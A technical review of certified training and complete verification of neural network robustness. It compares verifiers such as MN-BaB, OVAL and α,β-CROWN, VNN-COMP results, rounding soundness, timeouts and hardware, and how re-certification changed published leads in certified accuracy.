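MTL-IBP's gap between interval bounds and branch and bound shrank from 63 points at $2/255$ to less than one at $8/255$. Mao and colleagues provide a way to see why. Propagation tightness is the exact radius of an output divided by the radius that interval bounds give, computed after replacing the ReLU network with a linear one that matches it locally:

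$$\text{tightness} = \frac{\text{exact radius}}{\text{interval radius}}.$$

A tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact. For the sum $z_1 + z_2$ in the example, the exact radius is 2 and the interval radius is 4, so the tightness is 0.5.

At the smaller of the two usual radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower tightness, and the best had values close to 0. Little of these networks' robustness comes from exact interval bounds. At the larger radii, all the networks had much higher tightness, and it was no longer clearly related to certified accuracy. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the least tight network did not always have the highest.

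The tuned parameters are consistent with these measurements, since SABR's best box ratio and MTL-IBP's best weight are both much larger at $8/255$ than at $2/255$. A perturbation four times as wide leaves many more neurons unstable unless training prevents it, and branch and bound then runs out of time. Training for the larger radius therefore has to rely on interval bounds, and once these are nearly exact, a stronger verifier can certify few additional inputs.

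COLT, an older method, does not train on interval bounds. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB to certify a published COLT network for each radius. At $2/255$, COLT's certified accuracy was 61.02%, well above the 58.19% of the published CROWN-IBP network. At $8/255$, it was only 27.60%, compared with 35.30% for IBP. The verifier cannot fully explain the gap at $8/255$, because COLT's adversarial accuracy there was 31.81%, and no verifier could have raised its certified accuracy above that. The IBP network was therefore also more robust.

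### Networks trained only on attacks

With $\lambda = 0$ or $\alpha = 0$, nothing in the loss limits the growth of the boxes. Mao and colleagues trained ten such networks, one with ordinary adversarial training and one with EDAC in each of the five usual settings. For all ten, the verifier found no proof for any of the first ten inputs in 1,000 seconds each, as already described for one of the CIFAR-10 networks. This was true even for MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where adversarial accuracy was about 99%.

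De Palma's larger check covered four settings. The table compares his attack-trained teachers with networks of the same or nearly the same architecture, trained with interval bounds and guidance from the teacher. Certified accuracy is measured on the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds per image, and adversarial accuracy is measured on the full test set.

| Setting | Attack-trained: adversarial | Attack-trained: certified | Certified training: certified |
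|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

Tiny ImageNet is the exception, with 87 of 500 images certified. The small radius alone cannot explain this, because the ImageNet64 teacher had the same radius and no certified images. (The 500 ImageNet64 images are a hard sample, since the network from certified training has 13.96% certified accuracy on the full test set and only 5.6% on these images.) The penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which all of these teachers had in their training loss, may also contribute. It was ten times as large for Tiny ImageNet as for ImageNet64, and five times as large as for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$. The growth of boxes in linear layers depends on row sums of these absolute weights, so a larger penalty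 should make a network easier to verify even if training never computes an interval bound. However, the datasets and the length of training also differ, and De Palma did not vary the penalty alone to test its effect on certification.

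## Do different complete verifiers give the same figure?

Sound and complete verifiers would all give the same certified accuracy with unlimited time, but under a time limit one may finish on an input where another does not. Two widely used verifiers differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 networks produced by certified training, but complete verifiers differ much more on harder problems.

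### MN-BaB and OVAL on the same images

Kaulen and colleagues note that earlier work on certified training measured certified accuracy with either OVAL or MN-BaB. The published figures are therefore comparable only if the two verifiers give the same results. Mao and colleagues ran both on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| CIFAR-10 test images | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by both | 6,436 | 3,537 |
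| Certified by only one | 15 | 9 |
| Certified by neither | 3,549 | 6,454 |

Even if one verifier had proved all 15 of the disputed images at $2/255$, the two figures would be only 0.15 points apart. The actual gap is probably smaller. MN-BaB must have certified between 6,436 and 6,451 images, and only the MTL-IBP network in the benchmark has a figure in that range, 64.41%. If that is the network compared, MN-BaB alone proved 5 of the disputed images and OVAL alone proved 10, which puts OVAL at 64.46%. The same reasoning at $8/255$ gives 35.41% for MN-BaB and 35.42% for OVAL. Both gaps are much smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

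Mao and colleagues compare the number of disagreements with the number they would expect if the two verifiers succeeded independently, which is 4,585 at $2/255$. This is a weak test, because any two sound verifiers will fail on images that have counterexamples, and most will succeed on the easy ones. A stricter test leaves out both groups. On the MTL-IBP network, 3,231 images were misclassified or successfully attacked, and CROWN-IBP bounds proved another 2,331 without any splitting. The choice of complete verifier could matter only for the remaining 4,438 images, and MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on 15 of them, or 0.3%.

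Mao and colleagues attribute the agreement to the two verifiers' shared principles, and conclude that certification algorithms have reached a certain maturity. But these shared principles also make the verifiers fail on many of the same images. MN-BaB left 328 images undecided on this network, and OVAL proved only 10 of them. Accepting a proof from either verifier would raise the figure to 64.51%, but running both would take much more computing time and still leave 318 images undecided. The close agreement is therefore no evidence that either figure is close to the true robust accuracy.

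The conditions also favoured agreement, because MN-BaB had a long time limit and the network had few unstable neurons. With a shorter limit, a different architecture or more unstable neurons, the results for more images would depend on each verifier's speed, and the gap between their figures could grow.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every entry on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chooses whether its machine has a graphics processor. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an undecided problem earns nothing.

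MN-BaB and OVAL did not enter the competition in 2025 or 2026, so its results cannot extend the comparison above, but it does include networks of the same kind. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Konstantin Kaulen proposed 60 problems from six MTL-IBP networks, with an average time limit of six minutes. The table gives the number of proofs on these problems and on two sets of 200 problems from larger image classifiers, which had a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

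| Verifier | MTL-IBP networks (60) | CIFAR-100 (200) | Tiny ImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 125 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 88 | 75 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four verifiers all use branch and bound, and all ran on the same type of machine, so hardware does not explain the differences between them. NeuralSAT adds techniques from logic solvers, while PyRAT bounds neurons with shapes called zonotopes instead of α,β-CROWN's linear bounds. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting.

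α,β-CROWN proved more than four times as many of the MTL-IBP problems as PyRAT. That does not mean its certified accuracy would be four times as high, because the problems are a selection of mostly hard ones. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken in an initial run on the full test sets. For each network he drew two problems that it had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three on which it had timed out. In a full test set, the easy problems would dominate and most verifiers would settle them.

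The selection also favours α,β-CROWN, since the set was built so that 42 of its 60 problems were ones α,β-CROWN had already settled. The developers of α,β-CROWN also proposed the other two sets and removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, which is why SuperSimple proved nothing there. On a set of malware classifiers that was not filtered this way, SuperSimple proved 120 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

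Weaker verifiers sometimes settle problems that stronger ones do not. NeuralSAT proved two of the MTL-IBP problems that Vibecheck left undecided, although Vibecheck proved more in total. On two other problems, NeuralSAT took about 14 seconds, α,β-CROWN almost 70 and Vibecheck about 245. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a counterexample that the other missed. Running several verifiers can therefore settle more inputs than running only the best of them, although for MN-BaB and OVAL the gain was only 5 to 10 images in 10,000.

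How much a better verifier could add depends on how many inputs the current one leaves undecided. Two of the six MTL-IBP networks were trained for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, one a standard CNN7 and the other a wider version. These are the results from the initial run with α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Natural | Certified | Undecided | Certified if all undecided inputs are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
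| Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network leads by 5.76 points under α,β-CROWN, but the wide network could still be more robust. At $8/255$, about 1.3% of the inputs were undecided on either network, so no sound verifier could raise the certified accuracy of either by more than about 1.3 points.

### Settings of a single verifier

The same verifier can also give different figures on different runs, because settings such as the branching rule, the number of gradient steps and the use of cutting planes affect how many inputs it can decide before the time limit.

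Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured the effect of one such choice, namely how often the search computes a new bound. They observed that the bound nearly always rises as the verifier splits more neurons. In four of their five test networks, it never fell on at least 97% of the paths from the original problem to a final case. (In the fifth, the share was 72%. The bound can fall because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes after each split and may find worse ones.)

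If the bound rises steadily, the verifier doesn't have to compute it after every split. It can split several neurons at once, check whether the case is proved, and then search backwards for the point where the bound first became positive. One version doubles the number of splits between checks, then repeatedly halves the search range to find that point. Another uses the bound's rate of increase to estimate how many more splits are needed. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, these methods reduced the average running time by 17% to 30% compared with two existing verifiers.

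A saving of that size matters only for inputs whose verification would otherwise finish just after the time limit. However, the savings from several settings can add up, and competition entries often use different settings for different problems. NeuralSAT's developers stress that it runs without tuning, unlike many other verifiers, and the competition's organisers list reducing tuning among their aims for future years.

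A competition result for α,β-CROWN may therefore be better than a researcher would get by running the program with its default settings. Kaulen used the standard configuration for the initial run on the full test sets. This may leave some provable inputs undecided, but all six networks are treated alike. If researchers tuned the verifier only for their own network, part of the gain in certified accuracy would come from the tuning.

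### What rounding does to a proof

Each false proof from an unsound verifier raises the certified accuracy on a set of 10,000 images by 0.01 percentage points. The error is hard to notice because a verifier that wrongly certifies many inputs looks like a strong one.

One source of false proofs is rounding. Most networks run in single precision, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. In this format, the number $B = 16{,}777{,}216$ is so large that adding 1 to it gives $B$ again. Suppose that a network computes its margin as

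$$m = \big((x + B) - B\big) - 0.5.$$

In exact arithmetic, an input of $x = 1$ has a margin of 0.5. In single precision, the sum $x + B$ rounds to $B$, so the bracket becomes 0 and the margin is −0.5. A verifier based on exact arithmetic can correctly prove that the formula gives a positive margin, even though the program that evaluates it misclassifies the input. If the program computed $B - B$ first, the margin would be 0.5 again. The margin therefore depends on the order of additions, which can vary between processors and software libraries.

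The verifier rounds as well. If the exact lower bound is just below zero, rounding can push it above zero, and the verifier then wrongly reports a proof. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that it handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors. For a proof to cover the deployed network, the bounds must also allow for rounding when the network itself runs.

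Trained networks rarely contain numbers like $B$, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors can change a verdict only when the smallest margin is close to zero. Most branch-and-bound proofs hold despite them, even though the method drops a case as soon as the bound is positive, however slightly, because the bound is usually well below the true margin.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, violating the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with exact checking of counterexamples and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance admits more counterexamples, and each new one can contradict another verifier's proof.

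| Verifier | Accepted proofs, exact checking | Accepted proofs, with tolerance | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

The losses range from 0% to 2.5% of a verifier's proofs. Some of the lost proofs may be correct. A tolerance slightly changes the problem, so one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed one.

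The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample now has to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and a fixed version of the software recomputes its output. The counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if that output violates the property exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other verifier's proof stands. The organisers concede that the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not independent of the machine, because the reference software also rounds.

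### Tests with known answers

Programming errors can also make a verifier unsound, and their effects can be large. On ordinary problems they are difficult to catch, because a false proof is exposed only if someone finds a counterexample. In the 2026 competition, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems from two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other verifier proved more than 111. The designers of the set had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and no entrant found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems, against 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Some of its transformer proofs may therefore be false, although it may really be that much better on transformers.

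Two sets of problems in the competition test soundness directly. One encodes random logical formulas as networks, so the designers know the right answer to all 100 problems. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered them all correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one. The other set, SoundnessBench, contains problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier whose attack fails on such a problem must search further or leave it undecided, because any proof it reports would be false.

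| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples, so they are well hidden. The wrong answers may not be false proofs, because the competition also counts invalid counterexamples as wrong. Only false proofs would inflate certified accuracy. Another entrant, Agate, had 955 wrong answers across the competition, which its developer blames partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

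Problems built to expose errors do not show how common errors are on ordinary trained networks. The 460 image-classifier problems in the earlier table are more representative of such networks, and none of the five verifiers listed there gave a wrong answer on any of them. At least 84 of these problems have a known counterexample, which would have exposed a false proof. But SuperSimple's simple attack found 79 of the counterexamples within the time limit, and a verifier that begins with such an attack would rarely attempt a proof on those problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about images whose counterexamples are hard to find, where a false proof is most likely to go unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output their proofs, which would let others check a certificate without trusting the program that produced it.

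## How do timeouts and hardware change the figure?

A longer timeout or a faster machine can raise certified accuracy by letting the verifier finish more proofs. The gain is often small for the computing time it takes, because each input the verifier never settles runs for the full timeout.

### Certified accuracy as a function of the timeout

Let $t_i$ be the time that a given verifier on a given machine would need to settle input $i$ without a limit. For some inputs this could be years. With $N$ test inputs and a timeout of $T$ per input, the certified accuracy $C$ and the total running time $K$ are

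$$C(T) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \text{input } i \text{ is robust and } t_i \le T\}, \qquad K(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(t_i, T).$$

$C(T)$ never falls as $T$ grows, provided that the verifier runs the same search whatever the limit.

If the verifier is still running on $U(T)$ of the $N$ test inputs at the time limit $T$, raising the limit by one second adds about $U(T)$ seconds to the total computing time, since only those inputs use the extra second. Doubling the limit to $2T$ therefore adds at most $T \cdot U(T)$ seconds and raises the certified accuracy by at most $U(T)/N$.

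Raising the limit tenfold also raises the total at most tenfold. An input that runs for $\min(t_i, T)$ seconds under a limit of $T$ runs for at most ten times as long under a limit of $10T$, so $K(10T) \le 10\,K(T)$. The two sides are equal only if no input finishes before $T$.

### What the undecided inputs cost

If most inputs are either easy or hopeless, the total is roughly the number of undecided inputs times the limit. Mao and colleagues published the numbers needed to check this. The undecided inputs are those in the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, the limit was 1,000 seconds, and each test set has 10,000 images. For their MTL-IBP networks, the estimates compare with the reported certification times as follows:

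| Setting | Undecided inputs | Undecided × 1,000 s | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 7 | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 65 | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 328 | 91 hours | 75 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61 | 17 hours | 16 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 76 | 21 hours | 1.4 hours |

The estimate is close in two rows and too high in the other three. At $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, the reported total for all 10,000 images is 270,000 seconds. If all of that time went to the 328 undecided images, they would average 823 seconds each, so their true average can't be higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 67 seconds.

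So either many undecided runs ended well before the limit, or the reported totals leave out part of the work. Mao and colleagues do not explain the difference. Runs may have stopped when they ran out of memory, or several may have shared a GPU. A stated limit of 1,000 seconds therefore does not guarantee that every undecided input received that much time.

The estimate can also be far too low. The IBP network at $2/255$ has only 11 undecided images, which took at most 3 of its 36 hours. The verifier spent the rest of the time on images it settled.

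### Shorter limits on the same networks

Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of shorter time limits on the networks from their Pareto fronts, which no other candidate beat on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. They compared the fronts under their usual limit of 1,000 seconds with those under shorter limits.

| Networks | Shorter limit | Total at 1,000 s | Total at shorter limit | Saving |
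|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100 s | 1,311 hours | 208 hours | 6.3-fold |
| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 100 s | 1,585 hours | 227 hours | 7.0-fold |
| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 250 s | 208 hours | 119 hours | 1.7-fold |
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 250 s | 888 hours | 445 hours | 2.0-fold |

On CIFAR-10, a timeout of 100 seconds was enough to recover most of the configurations that were best at 1,000 seconds. Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds. The paper's main text makes a stronger claim than its appendix, describing the CIFAR-10 fronts as preserved.

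The paper reports a more than tenfold reduction in total time on CIFAR-10, but its totals show a six- to sevenfold reduction. Making the time limit ten times shorter on the same machine can reduce the total time by at most a factor of ten, by the inequality above.

Under the long limit, the 10 MTL-IBP networks took 1,104 more hours in total, all of it on inputs that ran past 100 seconds. Averaged over the interval from 100 to 1,000 seconds, 441 inputs per network were still running, or 4.4% of the test set. For the 11 SABR networks, the average was 494 inputs.

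Verifiers eventually prove some of these inputs robust, so the certified figures keep rising. Kaulen and colleagues found that longer limits moved the fronts towards higher certified accuracy, usually without changing their shape much. They conclude that papers still need long limits to report the strongest final figures, but that a search for good configurations can use much shorter ones. The exact gain from the last 900 seconds is unknown, but for the MTL-IBP networks it averages at most 7.5 points. If more than 748 inputs per network had still been running at second 100, the runs would have taken longer than the 208 hours they used.

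The study supports short limits for choosing among networks from one training method. Comparing methods is riskier, because some produce networks that take much longer to verify. These are the average verification times per input with the 1,000-second limit:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7 s | 14 s | 16 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 s | 9 s | 15 s |
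| SABR | 52 s | 16 s | 46 s |
| MTL-IBP | 47 s | 12 s | 37 s |

At $2/255$ on CIFAR-10, verification takes an average of 7 seconds per input for an IBP network and seven times as long for a SABR network. Fewer than 1% of the IBP inputs can therefore have reached the 1,000-second limit, so a longer limit could certify very few more. For SABR, at most about 5% can have reached it. A short limit is therefore likely to lose more proofs for SABR and MTL-IBP than for IBP. At $8/255$ the average times are similar, so the limit should matter less.

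The time limit may also affect comparisons between networks of different sizes. Kaulen and colleagues used a 300-second limit to compare five CIFAR-10 architectures, with five to nine layers, and to verify their MNIST networks. They caution that the shorter limit may favour smaller models, and that wider ones might gain a larger lead with more time. Each subproblem (one case in the branch-and-bound search) takes more computation for a wide network, so the verifier gets through fewer of them in 300 seconds.

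### A second is not a fixed amount of work

Suppose one machine runs the same verifier $s$ times as fast as another. Each solving time $t_i$ on the slower machine becomes $t_i/s$ on the faster one, so the certified accuracy at limit $T$ on the faster machine equals the certified accuracy at limit $sT$ on the slower one. A limit in seconds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hardware, and published evaluations differ in both.

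The table includes two evaluations from papers outside certified training. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) is an early comparison of complete verifiers. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a new way of choosing which neuron to split.

| Source | Verifier | Limit per input | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
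| *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* | Several, including Reluplex | 2 hours, or 1 hour for the largest sets of problems | One core of an Intel i7-5930K |
| De Palma and colleagues | OVAL framework with β-CROWN | 1,800 s, with earlier stops except on MNIST | Mostly Nvidia Titan V and Titan Xp |
| Mao and colleagues | MN-BaB | 1,000 s | RTX 2080 Ti for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, L4 for the rest |
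| Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 s, or 300 s for MNIST and extra architectures | H100 |
| Davis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | 200 to 450 s | A100 |
| Davis and colleagues | Marabou | 1,800 s | Four processor cores |

These limits are easy to misreport. Kaulen and colleagues cite a paper by De Palma and colleagues as an example of a 1,000-second limit, but that paper's appendix gives 1,800 seconds.

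Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both allowed 1,000 seconds per input, but an H100 is much faster than an L4 or an RTX 2080 Ti, so the same limit allows more search. Verification was not quicker on the faster cards in these papers, however. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network averaged 27 seconds per input on an L4, while Kaulen and colleagues' networks averaged 47 seconds on H100s. The verifiers and networks differ, and Kaulen and colleagues put less weight on interval bounds in training, which makes networks harder to verify. An input that times out also takes the full 1,000 seconds on any card.

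The batch size matters too. Verifiers on graphics processors bound many subproblems at once, a possibility that *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) exploits. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues takes the batch size $n$ as an input alongside the time limit. In each round it picks $n$ open subproblems, splits each in two and bounds the resulting $2n$. If a round takes $r$ seconds, the number of subproblems it bounds within the limit is about

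$$\frac{2nT}{r}.$$

A larger batch helps as long as $r$ grows more slowly than $n$, which it does until the card is fully busy. Memory also limits the batch size. Kaulen and colleagues chose the largest batches their hardware could hold: 1,024 subproblems for CNN7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for the wide CNN7 and 16 for Tiny ImageNet. Someone with the same verifier and 1,000 seconds but less memory on their card would have to use smaller batches and might certify fewer images.

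Faster hardware and longer timeouts change the certified figure less than you might expect from the differences in speed, because search trees grow so quickly. If no case closes early, each further level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, so ten times the speed or time limit takes the search only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ levels deeper. Real searches close some cases early, so the gain varies from input to input, but the calculation helps explain why an input still open after 100 seconds is often still open after 1,000.

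### Limits in subproblems or operations

One alternative to a timeout is to limit the number of subproblems per input. With fixed settings and batch size, this limit should give nearly the same result on fast and slow GPUs, and the result no longer depends on whether a proof happens to finish just before or just after a deadline.

A limit on the number of subproblems works less well for comparing verifiers, because subproblems can take very different amounts of work. On the small network Base, the linear-programming verifier BaBSR used far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN but took 20 times as long. Such a limit favors verifiers that spend a long time on each bound, because it doesn't count that time.

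The work per subproblem can change during a run. The 2021 paper on Lagrangian decomposition describes a verifier that changes the number of bounding steps based on a running average of how much each split raises the bound. Splits deep in the tree tend to improve the bound less, so running more steps on each bound there can be worthwhile. De Palma and colleagues used this adjustment in their evaluation. Two inputs with the same number of subproblems may therefore have received different amounts of computation.

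A limit on total computation, for example on the number of arithmetic operations, would account for both the tightness of the bounds and the size of the network. A wide network would still get fewer subproblems than a narrow one, as it does under a time limit, but the result would no longer depend on the speed of the graphics processor. Operation counts are hard to compare, however, because graphics processors run some operations less efficiently than others, and some verifiers divide the work between a graphics processor and a solver on the main processor. A verifier with a low operation count could still take a long time if its operations run slowly.

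Running time in seconds is easy to measure and reflects how long a user has to wait. On a single machine, it also allows a fair comparison between verifiers that use very different kinds of bounds.

### What faster verifiers add

A better algorithm has a similar effect to a faster machine, except that its speed-up varies between inputs. The gain can be very large when the older verifier leaves many cases unsettled. In the 2019 comparison, on a set of problems from small networks called ACAS, Reluplex settled 79.26% of cases in two hours, while the best branch-and-bound method settled 98.40% in one hour on the same processor core.

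Recent gains on image classifiers are more modest. The usual branching rule in α,β-CROWN, FSB, looks one split ahead. Davis and colleagues simulate two levels of splits, which shows how a choice affects the next one. Their score for a neuron is

$$S_0 + \lambda\,\frac{S^+ S^-}{S^+ + S^- + 1},$$

where $S_0$ is the immediate benefit of the split, $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of the two resulting cases, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The fraction favours splits that help both cases. Scores of 5 and 5 give 2.3, while scores of 9 and 1 give only 0.8, because the weaker case would still need a long search.

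Simulating splits takes time, so the verifier does it only in the first five rounds, when a bad choice affects the whole tree, and then returns to FSB. The speed-up in the table covers only proofs that needed branch and bound. Each set has 200 problems, except the CIFAR-10 ResNet set, which has 72.

| Network | Limit | Settled with FSB | Settled with lookahead | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
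| CIFAR-100 | 360 s | 112 | 112 | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 360 s | 59 | 60 | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 200 s | 83 | 83 | 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 450 s | 93 | 93 | 21.9% |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 200 s | 141 | 141 | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 360 s | 129 | 130 | 21.0% |

Lookahead sped up the proofs on every network but settled only two more problems in total. With a 360-second limit, a method that cuts every running time by 20% adds only the problems that used to take between 360 and 450 seconds. Few problems fall in that range. The problems that the verifier settled took between 6 and 24 seconds on average, and most of the others probably need far more than 450.

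The same idea helped Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, more. On one set of 235 problems, Marabou settled 47 within 30 minutes, up from 30, but on four sets of MNIST problems the changes were small and sometimes negative. Lookahead also adds a fixed amount of time at the start of the search. It cut the time for one hard problem from 538 seconds to 66, but raised the time for an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. A method like this can lose proofs under a very short timeout and gain them under a long one, so which of two verifiers is better may depend on the timeout.

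Other speed-ups shrink the domain that the verifier has to search. Davis and colleagues built on a recent version of α,β-CROWN, for which they cite *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). *Clip-and-Verify* uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain. If each subproblem covers a smaller region, its bounds can be tighter and it may need fewer further splits.

A faster verifier does not necessarily raise certified accuracy. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) changes the order of the search so that the cases most likely to contain a counterexample come first. This can find a counterexample sooner, but a proof must rule one out in every case, whatever the order. If the splits and bounds stay the same, the new order therefore saves time on inputs that have a counterexample and leaves the number of certified inputs unchanged. It can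 still leave fewer inputs undecided, which narrows the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

Since the undecided inputs take up so much of the time, a verifier can save a lot by stopping work on them before the limit. To do this, it needs a rule that predicts from the progress of the search whether a run will finish. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) presents a method for this. A perfect rule that stopped runs after 100 seconds if they would not finish would cut the estimated time spent on the 328 undecided images in Mao and colleagues' evaluation from 91 hours to 9, without losing any proofs.

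Early-stopping rules sometimes end a run that would have produced a proof within the time limit. This can't create a false proof, because the input stays undecided, but each robust image that the verifier abandons too soon lowers the certified accuracy on 10,000 images by 0.01 percentage points. The reported figure is still sound, but it may be lower than the stated time limit would suggest.

De Palma and colleagues used such a rule for everything except MNIST, so their verifier could stop well before 1,800 seconds if an input seemed likely to time out. Their hard inputs therefore did not necessarily get 1.8 times as long as those of Mao and colleagues, and the two groups also used different cards. A longer limit may also change which runs the rule abandons, so the certified accuracy depends on the stopping rule as well as the time limit.

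## What happened when published comparisons were redone with one verifier?

Several published leads in certified accuracy shrank when researchers ran the same verifier on every network. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, for example, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP fell from 8.87 percentage points to 4.38. However, most of the later comparisons also retrained the networks, and better training of the older methods sometimes mattered more than better verification.

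### How different verifiers ended up in one table

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues published two sets of figures for IBP, one from interval bounds and the other from mixed-integer and linear programming solvers. When Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP in 2019, they printed the interval figures beside their own results "for a fair comparison", since they had also used interval bounds to verify most of their own networks.

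At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the choice of verifier made little difference. The IBP network's certified accuracy was 26.48% under interval bounds and 27.09% under the solvers. Gowal and colleagues had published 31.56% for IBP, also under interval bounds, but they told Zhang and colleagues that reaching it required an extra loss term from adversarial attacks. This difference in training mattered about eight times as much as the choice of verifier. CROWN-IBP's 33.06% is therefore 6.58 points ahead of IBP without that term and 1.50 points ahead of IBP with it.

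At $2/255$ the verifiers did differ. CROWN-IBP's 53.97% came from CROWN-IBP bounds, while IBP's 44.12% came from interval bounds. The mismatch exaggerates CROWN-IBP's lead, but CROWN-IBP would probably still be ahead if one verifier were used for both. Zhang and colleagues also trained three IBP networks of their own for this setting, and the best of them classified only 50.28% of the test images correctly under attack, so no sound verifier could have certified more than that for any of the three.

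Later papers used stronger verifiers for their own networks but kept quoting the old figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP. By the time Müller and colleagues published SABR in 2022, the main comparison for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ involved five verifiers:

| Training method | Verifier behind the figure | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Interval bounds | 52.85% |
| CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP bounds | 53.97% |
| COLT | Mixed-integer programming | 60.5% |
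| IBP-R | β-CROWN | 61.97% |
| SABR | MN-BaB | 62.84% |

The two methods with the weakest verifiers come last, but a reader can't tell from these figures alone how much of that is due to training. The networks also differ in architecture, because Müller and colleagues quoted each method's best result, whatever the architecture.

In their table, they name MN-BaB as SABR's verifier and say that the other results come from the literature. They list the other verifiers only in an appendix, where they wrongly attribute the CROWN-IBP figure to interval bounds.

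### Why authors quote older figures

Mao and colleagues give computing time as the reason. A SABR network for CIFAR-10 took about 7 hours to train and about 28 hours to certify, so running a new verifier on a competitor's network can take longer than training one's own. In their benchmark, the reported times for the 30 final networks from certified training total about 20 days for training and another 20 for certification on single graphics cards. These totals exclude configurations they tried and discarded.

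Re-certification also requires the trained network. Müller and colleagues found no published IBP network for $2/255$, and neither networks nor code for IBP-R. Without the network, one has to retrain the older method, which means tuning it as carefully as one's own. Mao and colleagues say that papers systematically fail to do this. They add that published figures are usually the best of three training runs, so retraining with the published settings will rarely reproduce them.

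### SABR's re-certification

To their credit, Müller and colleagues checked their own comparison by running MN-BaB on the CIFAR-10 networks they could download.

| Radius | Training method | Certified, main comparison | Certified, MN-BaB | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 60.5% | 61.02% | 66.17% |
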